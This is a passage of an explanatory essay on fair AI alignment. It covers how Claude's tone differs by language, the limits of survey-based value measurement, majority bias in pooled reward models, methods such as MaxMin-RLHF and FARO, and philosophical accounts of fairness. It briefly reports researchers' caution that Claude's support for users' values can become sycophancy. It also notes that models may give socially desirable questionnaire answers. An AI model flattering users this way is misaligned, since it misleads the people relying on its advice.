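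Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. In their example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. If the plan has a serious flaw, the warmer answer may leave the Hindi speaker worse off.

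Anthropic doesn't know which properties of the training data cause these differences. It also doesn't know how many of the differences are desirable, since conversational norms vary between languages. The four scales in the study capture only about 15 per cent of the variation in values. The news site The Decoder points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, also labelled the values. If it detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, some of the measured difference between those languages could come from the labelling.

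### How far to trust survey answers

Trivial changes to the format of a survey question can shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions with answers on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Either change often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a study uses only one format, the country a model seems to resemble could therefore depend on that choice.

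*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, lists more problems that earlier research found. Correcting for the order and labels of the options moves models' answers towards an even split. Models also react to changes in wording that make no difference to people. The probability a model gives to an option often doesn't match the answer it writes out. This is a particular problem for Durmus and Ryan, whose methods rely on those probabilities.

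Some evidence suggests that models answer consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer all five times to 40 of the 47 questions in Pourdavood's analysis. Repeating a question doesn't test the effect of rewording it, but Pourdavood also removed the instruction to answer as if completing a survey. Refusals rose from 15 to 44 per cent, but the answers to the 33 questions that Claude still answered were nearly identical. Consistency depends on the model. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77 per cent of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so for 15 per cent.

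Forcing a model to choose can produce opinions it wouldn't otherwise express. In an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues, models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues found that some of that study's broad conclusions did not hold when models could also choose indifference. Without that option, a model with no preference still has to pick an outcome, and a slight tendency to pick the first answer can look like a judgement about whose life matters more.

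Another weakness is that Wightman and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their results describe how a model responds to a Bulgarian who writes in English. Given how much Claude's tone varies between languages, the same person might get a different response in Bulgarian. Translating the questions would help, but it could introduce errors.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether survey answers predict what a model does in conversation. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values of eight open models, first by their answers to standard questionnaires and then by how likely each model was to produce particular replies to everyday messages. The rankings from two values questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with the rankings from everyday replies. One of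 these questionnaires has the same 21 questions on personal values as the European Social Survey.

People's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures are related. Song and colleagues suggest that models can tell what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer, while an everyday message contains fewer clues. However, the replies came from a fixed list, so this test also differs from open conversation.

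A language model that matches people's answers on each question may still not reproduce how their opinions are related. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that statistical models of the links between answers differed between language models and people, even when the answers to each question had the same distribution.

These problems make small gaps measured in a single format unconvincing. The broad lean towards Western or richer populations is harder to dismiss, because researchers have found it using different surveys, models and scoring methods. But many of the studies share weaknesses, so they are not fully independent evidence.

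### Is agreement a benefit?

The case for treating agreement between a model's values and a user's as a benefit is strongest when the user wants advice. If someone asks whether to take in an ageing parent, advice that puts independence first may be hard to follow where relatives and neighbours expect children to provide care, and the user will face the consequences of ignoring them. A user who shares the model's values doesn't have this problem.

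The values and opinions that models favor may also affect whole societies. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model that over-represents some opinions could make people's beliefs more alike. Wightman and colleagues add that models now help to moderate content and retrieve information, where the people affected can't see which values shape the results. Kan and colleagues warn that a single cultural standard could lead people to mistake cultural differences for moral failings.

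However, a model can match a country's overall opinion and still serve some of its people poorly. Suppose 70 per cent of a country holds one view and 30 per cent the other. A model that reproduced this split exactly would get a perfect similarity score. But each user sees a single answer, which would match their own view 70 per cent of the time if they were in the majority and 30 per cent of the time if they were not. If the model always gave the majority view, dissenters would never see their own, which they may already have trouble finding elsewhere.

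Some survey questions also have better and worse answers, such as the one in the European set on whether human activity causes climate change. If people in a country are badly informed about this, a model that matched their views would be less accurate, and they would gain nothing from it.

The hardest cases are opinions that deny other people's rights. In the country least accepting of homosexuality in Pourdavood's data, the average answer was 1.12 out of 10. A model that matched it would tell a gay teenager there that something was wrong with them. The teenager is one of the people the model is supposed to serve, and probably needs its help more than most. Matching the average more closely would harm someone who never accepted it, which is hard to see as a fairer distribution of benefits.

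This argument doesn't justify every way in which models differ from public opinion. Claude's position on income equality was also outside the range of all 90 national averages, and reasonable people can disagree about that without denying anyone's rights. The same goes for how much to trust the United Nations, or how much obedience to expect from children. On questions like these, a model that always takes the same side gives one group's politics an advantage, and there is no obvious moral reason for it. (Whether a fair procedure could settle such disagreements is a question for a later section.)

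Agreement with a national average therefore doesn't seem to be a benefit that developers should try to distribute equally. They could equalise it by making a model answer at random, like the coin-tossing model, without making anyone better off. Ryan and colleagues themselves warn against training models on these survey answers to give them particular opinions. A gap in agreement is still a useful sign that a model may favour one side of an issue its users disagree about.

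### Several views, or the user's own

A model could instead set out the main views and let the user decide, so that dissenters and people in the majority could both find their position in the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4 already did something like this in much of its advice. In Pourdavood's test, 61 per cent of its replies presented several perspectives but leaned towards one, and 5 per cent gave them equal weight. Another 30 per cent made a clear recommendation, and that share rose to 80 per cent on gender and family.

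Balance also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose which views to include, and giving them equal weight is misleading when the evidence favours one side. A balanced answer can also be unhelpful to a person in distress who needs a clear one. A model that avoids contested subjects altogether isn't balanced. Zahraei and colleagues found this kind of avoidance in refusals to answer questions about the Middle East and North Africa.

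A model needs accurate information about what people think to present several views fairly. Similarity to survey data is a good test of this, because a question about what Russians believe has a correct answer. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer a question on sex between unmarried adults. The model gave a 74 per cent probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31 per cent of Russians chose, and 0.5 per cent to "morally acceptable", which 42 per cent chose. This was a stereotype, and a Russian user who got answers adapted to their country in this way would be worse served than one who got no adaptation.

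Local etiquette is easier for models to adapt to. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries, asking whether the characters' behaviour fitted local customs. The models got between 43 and 51 per cent right, where guessing would give about a third. With the relevant custom in the prompt, they got between 64 and 71 per cent. The paper also measured fairness by dividing each cultural group's accuracy by that of the best-served group. Having two models debate each story improved both accuracy and this measure. A model can identify a custom without expressing approval of it, so this kind of adaptation avoids some of the problems of matching opinions.

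Models could also adapt to the individual instead of the country, which respects dissenters. TAO Daily's *How does AI judge?*, citing Anthropic's 2025 research, reports that Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of cases, offered another perspective in 6.6 per cent and resisted in 3.0 per cent. The researchers cautioned that such support could sometimes become sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear.

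Kan and colleagues prefer locally aligned models. These might contain more knowledge of local life, but a national model could serve its country's minorities as poorly as a global model serves small countries.

A model can adapt its advice to people's circumstances without adopting the opinions around them. Pourdavood describes the pluralist position as helping people deal with the situation they are in without endorsing harmful practices. A gay teenager in a country where homosexuality is illegal needs to know the law, whom it might be dangerous to tell, and where to find help. The advice a model would give in Amsterdam could put the teenager in danger, even if the teenager agreed with all of it.

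## Training a model for the group it serves worst

Developers can keep an assistant from favouring the largest group without adapting it to each user. They can change the goal of preference tuning so that training prioritises the worst-off group or limits how much better the model serves some groups than others. In published experiments, these methods usually helped the intended group. But researchers invented most of those groups, and none of the studies below asked members of a disadvantaged group whether the finished model served them better.

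### How pooled ratings favour the majority

When a reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers, it usually assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), so r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

As before, σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters belong to a majority that prefers A nine times out of ten, and 20 per cent belong to a minority that prefers B nine times out of ten.

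| | Share of raters | Probability of preferring A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Minority | 20% | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Everyone together | 100% | 0.74 | +1.05 |

The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A reward model fitted to all the ratings therefore scores A higher by 1.05, which has the wrong sign for the minority. This happens even when the model is fitted correctly, because a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preference rates, weighted by each group's share of the ratings, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF*.

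Preference tuning can then exaggerate the majority's lead. It multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the tuned model gives A 74 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 89 per cent when it is 0.5. When the penalty is weak, with β at 0.1, the model gives A more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the fifth of raters who prefer B would almost never see it.

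The majority doesn't always win, because the result depends on how consistent each group's preferences are as well as on its size. If the majority preferred A only 55 per cent of the time and the minority only 5 per cent, the pooled rate for A would be 45 per cent and the reward model would favour B.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares this pooling to a voting rule. Developers have to predict how people would judge answers that nobody has rated, and decide how to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Dai and Fleisig argue that research has concentrated almost entirely on prediction, and they point out that the raters may not represent the population. The 80 and 20 per cent in the example are shares of raters, so the reward model would still score A higher by 1.05 even if half of the assistant's users agreed with the minority.

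### What the impossibility result proves

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a model tuned with one pooled reward can serve a minority. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two scores, both measured by that group's own reward less the drift penalty. One is the score of a model tuned for that group alone, and the other is the score of the model tuned on the pooled reward. Their proof gives a lower bound of the form

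alignment gap ≥ constant × [ε(1 − η)]²

Here η is the group's share of the ratings and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preference rates, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the example. For the minority, ε(1 − η) is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, exactly the distance between its own rate of 0.10 and the pooled rate of 0.74. For the majority, it is only 0.16. (The published theorem leaves out the square, although the last step of the proof requires it. The corrected bound is smaller but still above zero.)

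The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each group's choices follow the formula above, and its rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features of the text.
- The features vary enough for any difference between two groups' weights to affect the rewards.
- The number of ratings is unlimited.
- The model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.
- One group's preferences are further from some other group's than anybody else's are.

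The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, which makes the result more worrying, because collecting more ratings in the same proportions wouldn't remove the gap. But "impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem shows only that the pooled model is not the best one for the minority, and the gap it guarantees could be tiny. When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single model can be the best one for both, including the model that Chakraborty and colleagues propose instead.

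### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the maximin rule to preference tuning. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group:

1. The developer chooses how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Each reward model trains again on the ratings of its current members. The program repeats these two steps until the groups settle.
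3. The program estimates the average reward that each group gets from the assistant's current answers, and picks the group with the lowest.
4. A round of reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The program then returns to step 3, where another group may now be the lowest.

In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

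min_u E[r_u] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward for group u, E is the average over prompts and answers, and KL measures how far π has drifted from the starting model π_ref.

In the example with answers A and B, suppose each group's rewards are 1.1 for the answer it prefers and −1.1 for the other. A model that gives either answer more than half the time leaves the group that prefers the other answer worse off, so MaxMin-RLHF would give each answer half the time. If the pooled model always gave A, this change would raise the minority's chance of getting the answer it prefers from 10 to 50 per cent and lower the majority's from 90 to 50 per cent. The average across all raters would fall from 74 to 50 per cent.

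The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but ratings don't provide a common scale because they show only the difference between two rewards within a group. Adding 3 to every reward in the minority's model wouldn't change the choices it predicts, but the program would then treat the majority as worse off and always give A. One solution is to set the average reward of the starting model's answers to zero in every group. The program would then identify the group that had gained least from tuning, which isn't necessarily the group it serves worst.

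### Results with invented groups

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method, MaxMin-RLHF, by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. They simulated a majority of 80 per cent that preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20 per cent that preferred short ones. A program generated these preferences by measuring sentiment and length. Training with a single reward model made the reviews very positive but left them long, whereas MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. The test favoured the method because a review can easily be both.

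The larger experiment used Tülu 2 with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. In one pair of groups, the first preferred answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the second preferred answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the reward model predicted 72 per cent of its choices but only 42 per cent of the second group's, which is worse than guessing.

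GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' answers with those of the original Tülu 2. These are the percentages of comparisons that the tuned models won, judged by what each group wanted:

| Group wants | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Expert answers | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise answers | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
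| Informative answers | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly answers | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

In the last column, the minorities were the groups that wanted expert, informative and unfriendly answers. Training with one reward model gave them worse answers than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for them, without worse results for the majorities.

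However, Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin-RLHF models on equal groups, so part of that advantage may come from balanced data. The method leads a single reward model trained on equal groups by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. All six comparisons favour MaxMin-RLHF, but they share prompts and most of the differences are small. It's also surprising that one model could become both friendlier and less friendly than the original, so GPT-4 may have partly rewarded general quality.

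### When the worst-off group supplies few ratings

A reward model needs enough ratings from a group to learn that group's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served them worse as their share shrank. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the ratings before its results came close to the majority's, and many language groups would supply far less.

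The bound on the error in a group's reward model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings from that group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 ratings, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Training then focuses on maximising a reward that doesn't reflect what the group wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy relies on preferences that groups have in common. People who disagree about style may still all want correct answers. Their reward model first learns a small set of shared traits from everybody's ratings, then learns how much weight each group gives to each trait:

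θ_u = B × w_u

Here θ_u describes the preferences of group u, B contains the shared traits, and w_u contains the group's weights. The minority's ratings are needed mainly to estimate w_u, which may contain only two numbers. Training then maximises the lowest group reward, as before.

They tested this on film reviews and on school maths problems. In the film task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and partly about length. In the maths task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed reasoning. These are the minority's average scores, where higher is better:

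| Minority's share of ratings | Films, MaxMin-RLHF | Films, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, a model trained with the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped the minority when it supplied 10 per cent of the ratings or less, and more than doubled the maths score at 5 per cent. At 15 and 20 per cent, separate reward models did better on maths. This may be because the shared traits are only an approximation, which a group no longer needs once it has enough ratings of its own.

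The maths results are erratic, though. MaxMin-RLHF did better for a minority of 1 per cent than for one of 5 per cent, so some of the variation probably comes from chance in training. The researchers also built the common preferences into the groups, which favours their method. The main results give only the minority's scores, so we can't tell what the majority lost.

Sharing traits also doesn't make it easy to tell which group is worst off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of ratings that guarantees the right choice grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next. If Δ halves, the number rises sixteenfold. A group that supplies no ratings has no reward model, so neither method can put it first.

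### Naming the group in the prompt

The conflict between A and B disappears if the model receives the user's group as input, because it can give A to one group and B to the other. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the group's name to each prompt and tunes the model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Some groups can still get worse results because they supply less data or their preferences are harder to learn.

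Their program gives each group a weight and raises it fastest for the groups whose preferences the model predicts worst. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses (a measure of prediction error) of 1.0 and 0.5. Each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.1 × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the losses don't change, the worse-predicted group will have 73 per cent of the weight after 20 rounds. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight rises, so the weights would move less.

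This experiment used preferences from real survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-predicted country. It also reduced the differences between countries. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the approach may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they suggest a compromise between the worst group's result and the average.

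They measured how well a model predicts a country's survey answers, which is useful for describing opinion but a doubtful benefit to distribute. Loss can also be a misleading sign of who needs help. If the people in one country split evenly between two answers on every question, no model can get its loss for that country below 0.69, and training could keep giving the country more weight without improving anything for it. An assistant would also need to know the user's country, and would have to guess it for people who didn't want to state it.

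### Fairness constraints in the reward model

Instead of putting one group first, a developer can require the reward model to treat groups alike. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, do this with a method called FARO. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability to the answer that the rater actually preferred. FARO offers three constraints on these probabilities:

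- Demographic parity requires the average to be the same for every group.
- Equalised odds requires it to be the same among the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, and also among those it ranked wrongly.
- The constraint that the paper calls counterfactual fairness requires it to be the same within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

Training adds a penalty whenever groups differ by more than an allowed amount, and the penalty grows until the difference is within that limit. The paper's fairness guarantee is weaker when the smallest group has little data.

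If A and B from the earlier example were the only pair, and the reward model had no information about raters' groups, demographic parity would require it to score A and B equally. The average probability it gave to each rater's preferred answer would rise from 31 to 50 per cent for the minority and fall from 69 to 50 per cent for the majority. With many pairs, the model has more ways to meet the constraint, including levelling down.

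Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings that includes the raters' demographic details. They tested three small open models on questions about stereotypes. A question might ask whether Alice or Bob is better at maths when the text doesn't say. All three constraints reduced bias on these questions in all three models. In Gemma 2, demographic parity cut the bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9 to 63.2 per cent.

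These results don't show whether the worst-served raters gained. The benchmark measures stereotypes about the people mentioned in a question, not how well a model serves the people who supplied the ratings. The tests also made the comparison with the original language models rather than with ordinary reward models trained on PRISM, so the ratings themselves may have produced some of the improvement. The reward model chose among the available answers in these tests, which left the language model unchanged.

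### Ratings from real groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They rated responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than white participants did.

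The researchers then tuned separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs. Versions tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than those tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, versions tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and versions tuned on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'.

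The choice of raters therefore changes the model, but the study can't tell us which version serves whom better. Black participants didn't judge the versions trained on their own ratings. GPT-4o-mini may simply have an idea of emotional awareness that is closer to that of the white participants. (Human experts agreed with 85 per cent of its scores, but that doesn't settle whose standard it applies.)

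How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the responses that several of them had rated.

| Ratings used for tuning | Change in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| All of them | −24.2 |
| The average for each response | −22.9 |
| The majority's rating | −15.8 |
| One rating at random | −14.6 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −3.9 |

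Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as taking a majority vote, but the extra examples probably aren't the main reason for the better result. Averaging worked almost as well, even though it produces only one rating per response, as a majority vote does. The poor result from requiring full agreement is less informative, because that method left only about 15 per cent of the responses to learn from.

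Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A method that learns one reward for all women, or all conservatives, would therefore override the judgments of many people it is supposed to represent. MaxMin-RLHF partly avoids this because it groups people by their ratings rather than their demographics, but those groups may not match any population that a fairness study is meant to check.

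### A biased reward model and the assistant it trained

All methods that use a reward model assume that the reward model's preferences will carry over to the assistant. Ryan and colleagues tested this assumption with Starling, whose developers published both the assistant and the reward model they used to train it.

They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and wrote a sentence to answer each one. They then filled in the names of 181 countries in turn and recorded the reward for each version. After reversing the results for questions about something bad, they ranked the countries by their average position.

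The reward model ranked the United States above 99.4 per cent of the other countries and placed North Korea, Turkmenistan and the Central African Republic near the bottom. For the countries included in two Gallup polls of American adults, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so it acquired this ranking without learning directly from American raters.

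Ryan and colleagues also ranked the countries by how predictable each sentence was to Starling itself. This ranking had little in common with the reward model's, but closely matched those of other models built on Mistral, including the base model. An auditor who looked only at the reward model might miss this and conclude that Starling favoured the countries that Americans like.

Ryan and colleagues think the mismatch arose because questions about countries rarely or never came up during preference tuning. A reward model influences an assistant only by scoring the assistant's answers to the training prompts. If none of those prompts is about which country has the best flag, the reward model's ranking of flags has no direct effect, and the assistant keeps its base model's preferences. The researchers did not test this by adding such questions. They also measured the two rankings differently,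 and a sentence can be predictable just because a country's name is common. This makes the mismatch less certain, though it doesn't explain why the reward model's ranking was so close to the polls.

This result is compatible with Choi and colleagues' theorem about fairness transferring from the reward model to the assistant, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem guarantees only that an assistant trained with a fair reward model will be at least about as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model. If neither reward model influences a subject, both assistants will keep the base model's bias and the theorem will still hold.

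Auditing only the reward model can therefore mislead, because an assistant may not pick up its reward model's bias, or may keep its base model's bias even when the reward model is fair. An auditor should check the reward model on the kinds of prompts that developers used in tuning, and then compare the finished assistant with its base model on the same questions. A reward model's bias that seems harmless in one assistant can also matter in other uses. Another developer could use Starling's reward model to tune an assistant on questions about travel or immigration, or to choose among several drafts of an answer, where its ranking of countries would directly affect what people read.

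## Who decides what counts as fair

Before any method can help the worst-off group, somebody has to decide which groups count, what counts as a benefit and who should come first. In practice, a few companies make these decisions for users worldwide. Some philosophers would judge alignment by how people reach these decisions. On this view, alignment is equitable if its principles come from a process that treats everyone fairly, even if some people would have preferred different principles.

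### Three routes to shared principles

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues for aligning AI with principles that people can accept for their own different reasons, rather than having developers look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory couldn't convince everyone through evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about how to live, so building it in would mean imposing it. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, suggests three ways to find such principles.

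One way to decide what counts as fair is to start from what most people already accept. Human rights are the main candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer grounds for them. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, leave many questions open, and rights to goods such as health care have less support even though they give more guidance. This makes it harder to use human rights to decide how the benefits of alignment should be shared. A right not to be harmed rules out dangerous advice in Swahili, but it doesn't determine how well an assistant has to help with a Swahili business letter.

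Gabriel cites a review of 84 published codes of AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but real differences over what the principles meant. Two people can agree that AI should be fair but disagree about whether fairness covers who benefits from it. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

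Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this view, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

The veil of ignorance leaves open how to weight languages. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anybody. That person would weight languages by their number of speakers, as the global utility index does when τ is 1, because the chance of being born a Warlpiri speaker is tiny. Rawls's chooser doesn't know the odds and guards against the worst case, which could be speaking Warlpiri.

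The last route is to combine people's views, either by adding up their preferences or through voting and discussion. Adding up preferences runs into impossibility results, starting with the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one breaks at least one mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel is more hopeful about voting, because people who have endorsed a principle have more reason to accept it as binding. He leaves open whether individuals or states should vote. India would have over a hundred times as many votes as Bolivia if individuals voted, but the same number if states did. Neither arrangement would give a vote to Quechua speakers as a group, since they live in several countries.

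The three routes can lead to different principles, so somebody must first choose which one to use. Gabriel accepts that this could lead to a regress and suggests combining the routes. For example, human rights could limit what a majority may decide, which would protect a gay teenager in a country where most people reject homosexuality.

### Testing the veil of ignorance

An experiment can hide people's position in a game, even though it can't make them forget who they are. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), participants harvested trees in groups of four, in which some positions were much more productive than others. The other three players were bots, though most participants believed they were people. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible,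 which meant helping players who were already ahead. Some participants knew their position when they chose, and others did not.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
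| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

Odds 2.6 times as high would mean that if half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst-off, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would do so.

The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, about 30 per cent kept their choice, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil.

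Concern for fairness seems to explain these choices better than caution about ending up at the bottom. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51 per cent.

When the fifth study used neutral labels, participants still saw charts of what each rule would do but didn't read the word "disadvantaged", and the effect was no longer significant. The wording may therefore have influenced the earlier results, although with only 235 people, the fifth study could have missed a moderate effect. All five studies offered just two rules. Earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, found support for combining a minimum for everyone with as much as possible above it. The experiments therefore support giving some priority to the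 worst-off, but they don't establish that people would choose maximin over sufficiency.

### Claims of different strength

Developers often say that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that this standard gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and overlooks the need to justify a system to the people it affects. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter pressing a tenant to leave. Helping the landlord may harm the tenant, who isn't a user and never agreed to anything. Gabriel and Keeling want the assistant to follow principles that come from a fair process, so that its answers could be justified to both the landlord and the tenant.

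The landlord and the tenant may not have equally strong claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This is simple when people can divide the benefit, as with a budget for training examples. When they can't divide it, they can divide the chance of getting it, and the talk concludes that AI systems should sometimes decide partly at random.

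Randomness matters more when everybody uses the same system. Suppose ten employers use one model to choose between two applicants, whose claims to each job are weighted 60 to 40. If the model always picks the applicant with the stronger claim, the second applicant gets none of the ten jobs. If it picks at random each time, in proportion to the claims, the second applicant gets four jobs on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting none. Ten human recruiters would probably disagree often enough to give the second applicant a chance, but using a single model removes that disagreement.

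A developer who could add only one language a year might use a weighted lottery in the same way, so that larger languages wouldn't always be chosen ahead of smaller ones. Developers shouldn't randomise the answers themselves, because a patient who needs the correct dose gains nothing from having had a fair chance of getting it. Measuring the strength of a claim is harder. It might depend on how many people speak a language, how badly they need the assistant or how long developers have neglected them. People disagree about how to measure it, so Broome's rule can't replace a process for deciding.

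### One society's principles and a company that serves many

Rawls wrote his principles for the "basic structure" of a society, the institutions that do most to shape people's prospects, such as its constitution and economy. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is now part of that structure. Courts, welfare offices and lenders use it for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and over time these decisions can limit inequality or make it worse.

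Gabriel concludes that those who deploy such a system must justify it in terms that people with different beliefs can accept. They can't just appeal to private goals such as profit. They must also test the system beforehand and explain its performance in plain language. The system must respect basic liberties, which may now include privacy. It must also satisfy Rawls's difference principle by leaving the worst-off people in society as well off as any alternative design would.

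The theory is hard to apply to a global company. If a Kenyan hospital uses an American model to advise patients, the hospital is part of Kenya's basic structure and Kenyans can demand a justification from it. The company that trained the model is outside that structure. It isn't clear whether the company owes most to the worst-off Kenyan, the worst-off American or the worst-off user anywhere. The essay is about citizens and their own institutions and doesn't address this.

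A company could try to follow each country's own principles. Gabriel and colleagues allow that the right principles for an assistant may vary to some degree with local customs. But Gabriel's 2020 paper gives three reasons why this can't be the whole answer:

- Some societies accept oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't confer a right to decide how AI is used there.
- Even decent societies come into conflict because they have different ideas of what is right.
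- A global technology is hard to divide into national versions, as the internet has shown.

The third reason is weaker for today's assistants, which can follow different instructions in each country. But all the versions share the same pre-training, with the same gaps.

Gabriel is unsure whether principles of distribution apply to AI outside major institutions, such as much ordinary chatbot use. He does think these systems mustn't undermine just institutions. He also endorses the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that people have a right to be consulted about any technology that affects them enough. A company with users in a hundred countries therefore seems to have a clearer duty to consult them and justify its choices than to benefit them equally. Consulting only people in its home country would not meet that duty.

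### Who keeps the power

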